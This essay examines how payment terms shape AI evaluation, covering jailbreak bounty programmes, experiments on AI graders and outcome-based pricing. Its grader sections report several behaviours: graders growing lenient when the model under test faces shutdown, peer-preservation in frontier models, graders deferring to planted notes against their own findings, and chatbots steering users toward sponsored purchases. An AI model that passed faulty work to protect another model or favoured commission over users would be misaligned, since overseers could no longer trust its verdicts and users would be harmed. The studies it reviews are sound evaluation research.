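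There is no direct evidence here either that vendors conceal known faults. The suits against Scale and Surge concern wages and employment status, and neither Silva nor AlgorithmWatch describes a vendor hiding errors from a client. The prediction that vendors will conceal faults is based on their incentives and on how auditors and rating agencies have behaved in a similar position.

### When paying for accuracy helps

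*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk in which some workers could earn a bonus for good work. The bonus improved results in proofreading, where people who look harder find more errors, but not in tasks where extra effort made little difference. The paper also reports signs that workers treated even ordinary payments as conditional, because they believed buyers might reject poor work.

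Paying for agreement can also make workers more accurate. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared many social and financial incentives for online workers analysing content. Most had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when they had money at stake and had to think about how their peers would answer. This is compatible with the example of the three annotators, because if most people who read carefully reach the right answer, the majority answer is a good substitute for the truth, and paying workers to match it rewards careful reading.

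The accuracy bonus in Gujarat relied on back-checks. An AI company can similarly check annotators' work on familiar failures by planting test items with known answers, but it cannot plant a failure that nobody has thought of yet. The first annotator to flag such a failure may contradict the client's answer key, and a vendor that pays for matching the key would then record the flag as a mistake.

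## Red-teamers paid per accepted finding

Paying red-teamers a bounty for each accepted finding gives them a reason to report failures rather than overlook them. But the developer pays only for findings it accepts as valid, new and within the rules of its programme, and it may have reasons to reject even a true one. Red-teamers who need the money will look for failures the developer is willing to pay for, which may not be the ones that matter most to its customers.

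### From scope to publication

A bounty programme's scope lists the products and kinds of failure that can earn a reward. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bounty programme, and 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Policies that mentioned AI tended to accept failures that resemble ordinary security flaws. For example, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, which get a model to bypass its safeguards, and one of seven accepted hallucinations, where a model invents facts.

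Google left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty it announced in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asked people to report problems with a model's content through the product. OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both run private programmes for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) that expose dangerous biological information. Both companies choose the participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July.

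The red-teamer then submits a report detailed enough for the developer's staff to reproduce the failure. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which systems existed or which one covered their finding. Someone who finds a flaw in several developers' models may have to report it to each developer, because recipients rarely pass reports on.

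During triage, the developer's staff decide whether the failure is real and in scope, sometimes with help from a platform such as HackerOne. They also check for duplicates, since usually only the first valid report earns a reward. In its May 2026 security bounty policy, Anthropic warned that it was already working on a broad fix for one group of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, and would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix was going to cover them. A company has good reason not to pay for flaws it is already removing, but the person who reports one can't check whether the planned fix covers it.

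Staff then grade the severity of the finding, which usually affects the reward. Anthropic has published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that could help hackers. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Reviewers may raise the calculated grade but not lower it, which only partly limits their discretion if they also assign the scores behind it. Anthropic proposed the scale as a common way to describe risk, not to set rewards.

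Even a finding that staff confirm may not earn the full reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five of the company's test questions. OpenAI could choose to pay a smaller award to anyone who managed four. The developer usually also controls publication. Participants in Anthropic's private programme need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has since fixed. Its security bounty is more open, but researchers must still wait for written confirmation before disclosing a flaw.

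### The developer as judge

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI failures. The most common were that the failure had no demonstrable impact and that the model was behaving as expected. Some companies also excluded failures they could not reproduce consistently, and a few excluded those they could not fix. These rules are sensible for a security team with a limited budget, because anyone can get a chatbot to make a mistake within minutes and paying for every mistake would soon force a company to close its programme.

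The same rules can exclude failures that harm customers. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one conversation out of 50. A reviewer who repeats the question five times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, and may reject the report. If a million people ask the question, about 20,000 will get the dangerous answer. OpenAI may reward safety findings outside its listed categories, but they should point to specific steps that would solve the problem. A failure that nobody knows how to fix is also unlikely to earn anything, although customers might especially want to know about it.

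A developer also has reasons to judge findings fairly. It benefits from learning about failures before its customers do, and $35,000 is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. If it becomes known for rejecting good findings, skilled red-teamers will work elsewhere or publish what they know. Participants in the private programmes are less likely to publish, because they may face legal trouble if they break the non-disclosure agreement.

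Bounty hunters who disagree with a decision have few options. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), which covers ordinary software bounties, explains that bounty platforms can mediate but generally cannot overrule the company running the programme. Of the hunters who discussed mediation in interviews, eight were negative about it and five were positive. Four thought the platforms favoured the companies that paid them.

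There is some evidence that decisions depend on more than the finding. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2025) compared very similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts, and found that reporters with better reputations tended to get the better result. Those reporters may have supplied stronger evidence in screenshots or videos, which a comparison of the text would miss. The study also does not show that companies reject findings for being embarrassing.

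Testing for that kind of bias would require data on rejected findings, but there are no public figures for how many AI findings developers have rejected or why. Particle News reports that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and March 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025. Both figures cover only reports that earned a reward.

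Software security offers only a rough guide. Companies had not accepted 1,400 (14%) of the 9,942 HackerOne reports that Zheng and colleagues collected, but the collection contains only reports that were later made public, so the true rejection rate could be very different. Some rejected reports also describe real flaws, because HackerOne's "Informative" label covers some flaws that the company considers too minor to act on or tolerates to keep a convenient feature.

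### A quick finding and a slow one

The chance of rejection can also change which failures red-teamers look for. The curl project, which makes a widely used open-source program for transferring data, used to pay $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN. Suppose a red-teamer can find and write up a minor flaw in 10 hours, or spend 100 hours looking for a critical one with a 60% chance of success. If the project paid for every real flaw, the red-teamer would earn $50 an hour from minor flaws and an average of 0.6 × $10,000 / 100, or $60 an hour, from looking for critical ones.

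Now suppose that only 80% of the minor findings and 50% of the critical ones earn the reward. Critical findings are rewarded less often because somebody else has more time to report the flaw first, and because reviewers have more to dispute. The red-teamer now averages $40 an hour looking for minor flaws and $30 an hour looking for critical ones, and so is better off looking for minor flaws. Looking for critical flaws is also riskier, with a 70% chance of earning nothing for 100 hours of work. The project would have to raise its top reward to about $13,300 to make the average earnings equal.

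Higher rewards seem to attract more serious findings. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important domains from $31,337 to $101,010, but left the reward for the least important domains unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the six months after the change with the previous year and a half. The number of flaws with reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no similar rise in two Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same. The number of newcomers did not increase, but a few of them were unusually productive.

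These numbers are small, most of the researchers worked for Google, and the flaws were in conventional software. Still, the response suggests that experienced hunters could have found more serious flaws earlier but did not think the search was worth their time.

Paying only the first reporter rewards haste. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the race to submit first often produces reports that lack essential details. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), one maintainer thought it unfair that a hunter with a better report could lose the bounty to whoever sent the first valid one.

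### Floods of invalid reports

Developers have a strong case for strict acceptance, because bounty hunters can profit from submitting findings that are probably wrong. If rejection costs nothing, a report is worth sending whenever the reward multiplied by the chance of acceptance exceeds the cost of preparing it. For a $500 reward and a report that takes $100 worth of time to write, the chance has to be above 20%. If an AI model can produce the report for $1, the chance only has to be above 0.2%. This is also a flagging threshold, but it applies to the chance that the developer will accept the finding, so a hunter may submit a doubtful finding that might be accepted and withhold one they are sure of if they expect the developer to refuse it.

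Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, estimated that one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, but that the share fell to one in 20 or 30 as people began to send AI-generated reports. If each report takes two hours to check, finding a real flaw went from taking 12 hours to between 40 and 60. Curl then stopped paying bounties. By April 2026, more than 15% of reports described real flaws again, and Stenberg no longer considered bad AI reports a problem. Better AI models may have helped, but the timing suggests that the bounties had attracted many of the bad reports.

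Larger companies have tightened their rules as well. In March 2026, Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty programme (CSO Online, 2026). In October it suspended most of the programme until 2027 because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Apple capped the number of open reports in August, and there are concerns that credible reports could face delays (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). GitHub now has separate public and private programmes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

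AI screening could reduce the work, but not by much if it is too lenient. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, a model from 2025, to sort their HackerOne reports, it caught only 28% of the invalid ones in the test set. Newer models may do better.

HackerOne's submissions rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share describing real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25%, so real findings grew about as fast as invalid ones. When the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused submissions, HackerOne cited the gap between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, one of the affected projects, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them.

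Stricter rules can worsen the bias towards quick findings. If a developer requires another 20 hours of work to prove a critical flaw, pay for the slow work in the earlier example falls from $30 to $25 an hour. Moving bounties into private programmes keeps out careless strangers, but it also excludes the occasional outsider who has noticed something nobody else was looking for.

### Fixed fees and salaries

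A developer can also hire a red-teaming firm for a fixed fee or employ its own team. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) contrasts fixed in-house testing budgets with bounties, where spending rises with the number of findings. Testers paid for their time have time to investigate the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 50. They could ask the question 500 times and report how often the chatbot fails, without worrying that a stranger will report the problem first.

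A fixed fee doesn't reward red-teamers for finding more failures, and work on a two-week contract may end before they can prove a complicated one. A red-teaming firm may also want the client to hire it again. If the client asks for tests of medical answers a week before launch, the firm has reason to report a dosing failure but little reason to look for similar failures in legal advice.

A salaried team can work on a problem for months and usually knows more about the system. Its members are paid whether or not a finding is accepted, but their employer controls their promotion and can reassign them. They may hesitate to press a finding that would delay a colleague's launch, or may have come to see a familiar weakness as normal. No public study seems to compare what the same red-teamers report under the three contracts, so the differences in the table are predictions from the incentives.

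| Contract | Reward for one more finding | Failures most likely to go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty per accepted finding | The bounty, if the developer accepts it | Those out of scope, hard to reproduce or slow to prove |
| Fixed fee per engagement | None now, though a good record may bring in other clients | Those outside the agreed tests or too slow for the schedule, and unwelcome ones if the firm wants more work |
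| Salaried team | None directly, though it may help or harm a career | Those that would delay a launch, or that insiders have come to accept |

The contracts also differ in what a developer can learn when nobody reports a failure. A developer can require a firm or a salaried team to record every test, including those that found nothing wrong. Bounty hunters have no reason to write up unsuccessful searches, so a developer that receives no reports about its chatbot's medical advice can't tell whether 100 people tested it or none did.

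## How AI graders respond to pressure to pass

An AI grader can read every answer a chatbot gives and record a verdict on each, so a developer that uses one at least knows which answers were checked. The grader isn't paid, so acceptance pay can affect its verdicts only if something else takes the place of money.

The operator could state the consequences of a verdict in the grader's prompt, or train the grader to agree with past verdicts, including approvals that were too generous. It could also compare several graders and keep the one that passes the most outputs, which would raise the pass rate even if no grader reacted to pressure. Researchers have tested the first method directly. They have also shown that training and the choice of model can change how lenient a grader is, but there is no public evidence that developers have used either to get more passes.

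Graders can also tend to pass faulty work when they have been told of no consequences, which is ordinary leniency. An incentive effect is a change in the verdicts on the same outputs when only the consequences change. A back-check that only counts false passes can't distinguish the two. They need different remedies, because keeping the consequences out of the prompt would remove an incentive effect but not ordinary leniency.

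### Telling the grader what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three AI graders the same 1,520 responses to label as safe or unsafe. The responses were to harmful requests from HarmBench and WildGuard and to general questions from MT-Bench. Each test set had equal numbers of good answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals and openly harmful answers.

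Each grader judged every response under four framings, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In the neutral framing, the system prompt described the grader only as a helpful assistant. The other three framings each added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently retired, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues highlight a fall in unsafe verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt mentioned release to millions of users, the model judged 23.3% of subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe, down from 33.1% (about 35 of 150, down from 50). In their discussion, they attribute this fall to the threat of shutdown, but that threat reduced the figure by only 2.3 points.

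| Subtly harmful responses labelled unsafe | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| HarmBench: DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| HarmBench: DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| WildGuard: Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| WildGuard: DeepSeek-R1-32B | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
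| WildGuard: DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Averaged across graders and framings, unsafe verdicts on these responses fell by 5.9 points on HarmBench but only 1.3 on WildGuard. DeepSeek-V3 was the only grader that became more lenient under every framing on both.

### How strong is the evidence?

Gupta and colleagues divide the results from HarmBench and WildGuard into 72 comparisons and count 58 as lenient, including those in which nothing changed. In their detailed results, unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10, so the falls and ties add up to 56, not 58. Six of the ties involve refusals that Qwen2.5 never labelled unsafe under any framing, so its verdicts could not have become more lenient. On WildGuard alone, unsafe verdicts fell in 16 comparisons and rose in 13.

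Most comparisons still show a fall when ties are excluded, but the 72 comparisons are not independent because the three framings share one neutral run for each grader. If that run happened to be a little strict, all three framings would look lenient. Averaging the three framings leaves 24 comparisons, with 17 falls, five rises and two ties. Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided towards leniency a little under 1% of the time. The shift towards leniency is therefore probably real, at least on HarmBench, but the evidence is weaker than the reported probability of less than 0.1% suggests.

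The researchers also tested five individual comparisons, which they describe as the largest, and report that all five are statistically significant falls. But DeepSeek-V3's unsafe verdicts on MT-Bench refusals rose by 11.3 points under the threat of shutdown, a bigger change than four of the five.

One of the reported significance levels also looks too strong. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe verdicts on misleading MT-Bench answers fell from 59 of 80 to 49, and Gupta and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001. Their test compares how many verdicts changed in each direction. Even if all ten changes went the same way, the usual two-sided version would give about 0.002. With around 100 comparisons, a few would also look significant by chance.

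A softer verdict was not always worse. In 21 of the 46 falls, the responses were good answers or refusals, so the grader was raising fewer false alarms. Gupta and colleagues describe the subtly harmful responses as deliberately ambiguous, so it is hard to know how many of the missing flags on those responses were false passes.

The consequences in this experiment fell on the model under evaluation, not on the grader. The grader was therefore more like the employers who gave freelancers generous public ratings than like an auditor who loses a fee. In the threshold model, this resembles an increase in C, the loss from a false alarm. If eC rises from 50 to 150 because a mistaken flag could now shut down a sound system, the threshold under equal pay rises from 17% to 38%. A conscientious human might make the same adjustment.

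That defence doesn't work for the wide-release framing, in which a false pass would harm more people and the threshold should fall. Perhaps the graders favoured the model under evaluation, since a pass was the better outcome for it in every framing. They may also have reacted to the extra text regardless of its content. The experiment can't rule this out because none of its framings added an irrelevant sentence.

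DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and Gupta and colleagues report that it acknowledged the consequences in none of 4,560 reasoning records. They searched for particular words, which could miss a paraphrase. But their list includes ordinary words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently", and it would be surprising if none of these appeared in thousands of discussions of mostly harmful content. The search may have used narrower patterns than the published list, or it may have failed on some records. The detailed results include only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

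All three graders were open-weight models well behind the current frontier, but newer models can also act protectively. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found this behaviour in models including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found similar behaviour towards a human colleague who would lose their job.

### When the audited model replies

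Audited companies can often answer an auditor's objections before the verdict becomes final. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 post by Krishnan on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a test of how such replies affect AI auditors. In each of 150 cases, one AI model defended a decision about a purchase, an exception to access rules or the disclosures in a model card (a document describing a model's performance and weaknesses). The model had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the written policy. The auditor gave a private verdict, read the other model's reply in most cases, and then gave a final verdict.

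Without a reply from the audited model, the auditor approved none of 25 unsupported decisions. With a reply, the auditor switched from objecting to approving in 12% of cases, even though the reply contained no new evidence. In one example, the audited model admitted the gap but argued that disclosure and later testing could deal with it. Krishnan counted approvals with caveats as failures, so some of these verdicts may still have mentioned the problem.

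A reminder to stay independent and not to mistake confidence or polish for evidence reduced the rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned model cards and were concentrated in cases where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could see the auditor's full reasoning, which let the model address the exact point the auditor doubted.

The comparison between cases with and without a reply is fragile, because even if the true failure rate were 12% in both, 25 cases would produce no failures about 4% of the time. Nothing rewarded the auditor for approving, so the test measures the effect of persuasion rather than incentives, but a developer with money at stake would have the same opportunity to persuade. Krishnan suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if it receives evidence on the missing point, or withdraws the requirement and explains why. He concedes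 that this may be too strict, since a better analysis of the same facts can justify changing a verdict.

A confident statement from a supposed expert can sway graders even more. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that could run code and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it met, or failed to meet, the requirements. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that graders had got right without it.

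In at least two-thirds of these reversals by the two Claude graders, the grader investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The human advisers on commission seem instead to have convinced themselves. A reviewer can at least spot when a grader's written reasoning contradicts its verdict.

The pressure doesn't always favour a pass. On four of the five groups of tasks that Brown and colleagues used, a note alleging failure did more damage than one alleging success. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points when the prompt included a random low score from a supposed earlier evaluation. Every earlier score in that experiment was below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise acceptance. But a developer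 could plausibly benefit from including its own favourable review in the documents for an AI auditor.

### Pressure from the partner and the client

The experiment closest to an ordinary audit is Wang's *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), in which nine current models assisted a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. In each case, management had recorded an amount, such as a reserve for warranty claims, that was $1.1 million below the audit team's expectation. Management gave two explanations, each accounting for $550,000 of the difference, but its documents supported only one. The right estimate was therefore halfway between the two figures, and the models found it in 371 of 432 trials.

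Wang then continued each of those 371 trials with several different messages. The audit partner, a colleague or the client's chief financial officer told the associate, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. When the client wanted a lower figure, which would have increased its reported profit, the models gave way in only two of 371 trials, neither involving a GPT-6 or Claude model.

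The partner had more influence. When the partner said an estimate was too low, the six GPT-6 and Claude models raised it in 25% of trials, compared with 4% when merely asked to confirm or revise it. These models rarely lowered an estimate for anyone, but two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, lowered theirs in 81 of 86 trials when the partner asked.

The audit partner's influence on the model could matter more in practice than the client's. A client that threatens to take its business elsewhere will usually pressure the partner rather than the software. If the partner then tells a compliant model that its estimate looks too high, the client's pressure affects the audit even though the client never contacted the model.

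In other messages, the client said it would be recruiting and the associate would have a good chance of a job if the audit went well. The models referred the matter to someone more senior at the firm in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the client instead added an irrelevant sentence about moving offices. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the GPT-6 models referred the matter in 72% of trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. Hints from the partner or the client also made the models less likely to change their estimates as requested.

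This is good evidence that current models resist a client's obvious attempt to buy a result. It is weaker evidence about a client who offers a plausible explanation, because the finance chief gave no reasons and the job hint is a textbook threat to independence. The inducement was also meant for the human associate, not the model.

Other work Wang cites suggests that interested parties can sway AI evaluators in less regulated settings. An AI agent assessing sales leads accepted a sales representative's claims in nearly every case where company records contradicted them. Auditing standards explicitly warn against relying on a client's unsupported word, and models may have learned that rule better than a general habit of scepticism.

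### Lenient with nothing at stake

A grader can pass faulty work without any pressure. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI graders on 1,019 records of AI agents operating websites, phones and desktop software. The graders only had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled each record independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the agents' attempts had failed.

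Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all the graders' errors and was the most common error for every grader. Overall, graders wrongly accepted failed attempts three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and the strongest graders did so about twice as often.

These ratios somewhat exaggerate the leniency, because there were more failed attempts than successful ones. The most accurate grader, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 11.1% of failed attempts and rejected 8.9% of successful ones, which is close to balanced. Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open-weight model, passed nearly every successful attempt but rejected only 46% of failed ones. A few graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were too strict.

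The agent's own account seems to cause much of the leniency. Sun and colleagues found that removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the grader saw changed only 5% to 7%. Graders can therefore easily miss a failure when the agent ends by confidently claiming success.

A developer could also end up with a lenient grader just by saving money. Judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100. On a subset chosen for its difficulty, Opus 4.8 was 69.7% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the best grader that cost less than $3. Many of the cheaper graders passed most of the failures in that subset. If a developer picks one of them, the developer's pass rate may rise as much as if it had deliberately chosen a lenient grader, and outsiders who see only the pass rate could not tell why.

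A majority vote among the top three graders was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single grader, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

Sun and colleagues also found that 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when they reran the same grader with some randomness in its output. Gupta and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with similar randomness. Most such changes cancel out, so if 9% of verdicts on 150 responses changed at random, the total would typically move by about 2.4 percentage points. Noise of that size could explain many of DeepSeek-R1's smaller shifts, but probably not its fall of 9.8 points.

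### Choosing, instructing and training a grader

Graders with similar accuracy can differ widely in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 combinations of models, prompts and settings on one classification task. Their accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but on a group of borderline items, GPT-5.5 and two other models never gave the lenient verdict, while Gemini 3.7 Flash always did. More detailed prompts also made graders stricter.

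Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 850 are clearly sound, 50 are clearly faulty and 100 are borderline. Half of the borderline answers are faulty. A grader that passes every borderline answer reports a pass rate of 95%, and one that fails them all reports 85%. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. The developer could choose the lenient one and truthfully claim that no available grader was more accurate.

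An operator that wants more passes can also instruct the grader to be lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) found that telling Llama 3.1 8B to give partial credit and overlook minor errors cut its grading accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The best graders in that comparison barely changed. A grader that does this is following an instruction rather than responding to an incentive, but the result for the developer is the same.

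Training a grader on past human approvals could make it pass more bad answers than the human reviewers did. Suppose reviewers passed 70% of chatbot answers that promised refunds the shop does not give, and training rewards the grader for matching their verdicts. If the grader can't tell which of these answers the reviewers would have rejected, it does best by passing them all. It then agrees with the reviewers 70% of the time, compared with 30% if it flagged them all, but the false-pass rate rises from 70% to 100%. No experiment described here has tested this.

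Training can also make a grader stricter. Sun and colleagues trained two graders on verdicts that several strong models agreed on, then trained them to recognise failed attempts that end by claiming success. The larger grader accepted 85.0% of successful attempts and caught 86.2% of failed ones.

A developer can also get better results by submitting several versions of a model and publishing the best score. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which the evaluator sold developers extra submissions and early access to its tests. AI models made decisions for developers, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules determined scores and customers' satisfaction. In two runs, these sales widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction by 0.011 and 0.008, compared with matching runs without them.

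Two runs are very weak evidence. If the sales had no effect and each run were equally likely to widen or narrow the gap, both would widen it a quarter of the time. The sales reduced market concentration in these two runs but increased it in 30 runs where simple rules made the decisions, and neither result is statistically reliable. The simulation also can't show whether a paid evaluator would loosen its standard, because the extra submissions are a form of rating shopping, which inflates scores even when the evaluator is honest.

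### Graders and advisers on commission

The closest direct tests of commission involve AI advisers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put models in situations where the user's interest conflicted with the chatbot operator's revenue. In the flight-booking test, an assistant could help the user or earn commission on sponsored flights costing $1,200 to $1,500, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*.

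Most of the models favoured the company in many of the situations. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT 5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options in 94% of trials, and Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24%.

Users may be able to undo much of this bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, though this remedy didn't apply to harmful products. People who rely on an AI grader's certificate usually can't make such a request, because they never see the grader's prompt.

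Other researchers have built related tests. *TourMart* (2026) offers a way to measure whether AI travel agents steer customers towards products that pay commission. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), the prompt tells an AI financial adviser to maximise its commissions. The adviser earns nothing if the investor pays for a second opinion, which resembles acceptance pay with a back-check. However, because the prompt makes commissions the goal, a bad recommendation may show only that the model follows instructions.

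Models also seem to adapt to the incentives of the people they serve. Wang cites a study in which models more often recommended cutting investment when the executive they reported to had a bonus tied to current earnings. Yet in Wang's own experiment, a client's hint of a job led most models to escalate. Models may treat their operator's commercial interests as legitimate instructions and an outsider's offer as a bribe. If so, the risk for AI graders comes mainly from the company that runs them.

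There seems to be no published experiment in which a grader or its operator earns a commission for each pass. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving the same grader a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels and changing only the payment terms. The operator would earn a fee for each pass in one version, the same fee for each flag in another, and the same fee for either verdict in a third. A fourth version would replace the fee information with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and repeating that version would measure random variation. If paying for passes increased false passes and paying for flags increased false alarms, the grader would be responding to the incentive. If both payments moved its verdicts in the same direction, it would probably be reacting to the mention of money.

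## Deployers paid per accepted output

Under outcome-based pricing, a business pays for each query an AI agent resolves or each task it completes, rather than for per-seat software licences or usage. The deployer selling the agent is therefore paid only for accepted outputs. Intercom launched Fin with this pricing in 2023, and Zendesk, a rival in customer-service software, adopted it in August 2024, according to IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun to offer some major customers similar terms. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey of companies building AI products in which 23% used this pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

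The Taiwanese news report *AI成果計價遇測量困境 業界籲建立明確標準* (葉, 2026) lists prices per resolved conversation of $0.50 at HubSpot, $0.99 at Intercom, and $1.50 or $2.00 at Zendesk, depending on whether the client commits to a volume in advance. Buyers can't easily compare these prices because the sellers have no common standard for what counts as resolved.

### What counts as a resolution

Intercom and Zendesk both count some silent customers as satisfied. When Intercom's Fin works inside another company's help desk, Intercom counts 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer as a resolution. Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI agent dealt with the request. Since May 2026, Zendesk has charged for "verified" resolutions, which pass this check, but not for "contained" ones, where the customer went quiet but the conversation failed the check.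 Sierra, which builds AI agents for individual companies, agrees the criteria with each client beforehand, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

| | Intercom's Fin | Zendesk | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client pays for | An answer after which the customer asks for no more help, and some planned handovers to staff | A request resolved without staff | An agreed result, such as a resolved query, a sale or a customer who decides not to cancel |
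| Who or what decides | Intercom's software, from the customer's behaviour | Zendesk's language model, from the text | The criteria in the contract |
| Whether silence counts | Yes, if Fin's last message was an answer | Yes, if the model judges the request resolved | Depends on the contract |
| Charge for a handover to staff | None, unless the client set it up as an outcome | None | None in most cases |
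| How to dispute a charge | The client can look up each charged conversation, but there is no stated procedure | No stated procedure | No stated procedure |

Zendesk earns money when its own AI grader passes an output, so its check resembles the experiment that nobody seems to have run on AI graders. There is no public evidence that the check is lenient, and Zendesk gives up revenue whenever it classes a conversation as contained. The check also seems stricter than the one it replaced. Zendesk previously used an AI evaluation to confirm that the bot's response was relevant, and a relevant response can easily fail to solve the problem.

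Some accounts of Fin's pricing make it sound stricter than it is. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Intercom as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. That may have been true at the launch, but Intercom now also charges when the customer doesn't reply. Its current rules also seem inconsistent. Sher states that Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a human at any point. But under one setting, Fin first collects details from a customer who has asked for a person, and if the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

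### A bill for 1,000 conversations

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's chatbot. It solves the problem for 600 of them and passes 250 to staff, while the other 150 give up without saying so. The table applies Fin's price of $0.99 under different definitions of a resolution. It assumes that half of the 600 confirm their problem was solved, and that an AI check would count 95% of the solved conversations and 40% of the abandoned ones as resolved.

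| What counts as a resolution | Conversations charged | Bill | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer followed by thanks or silence | 750 | $742.50 | 75% |
| The same, if an AI check agrees | 630 | $623.70 | 63% |
| Only an answer the customer confirms | 300 | $297.00 | 30% |
| A problem that is really solved | 600 | $594.00 | 60% |

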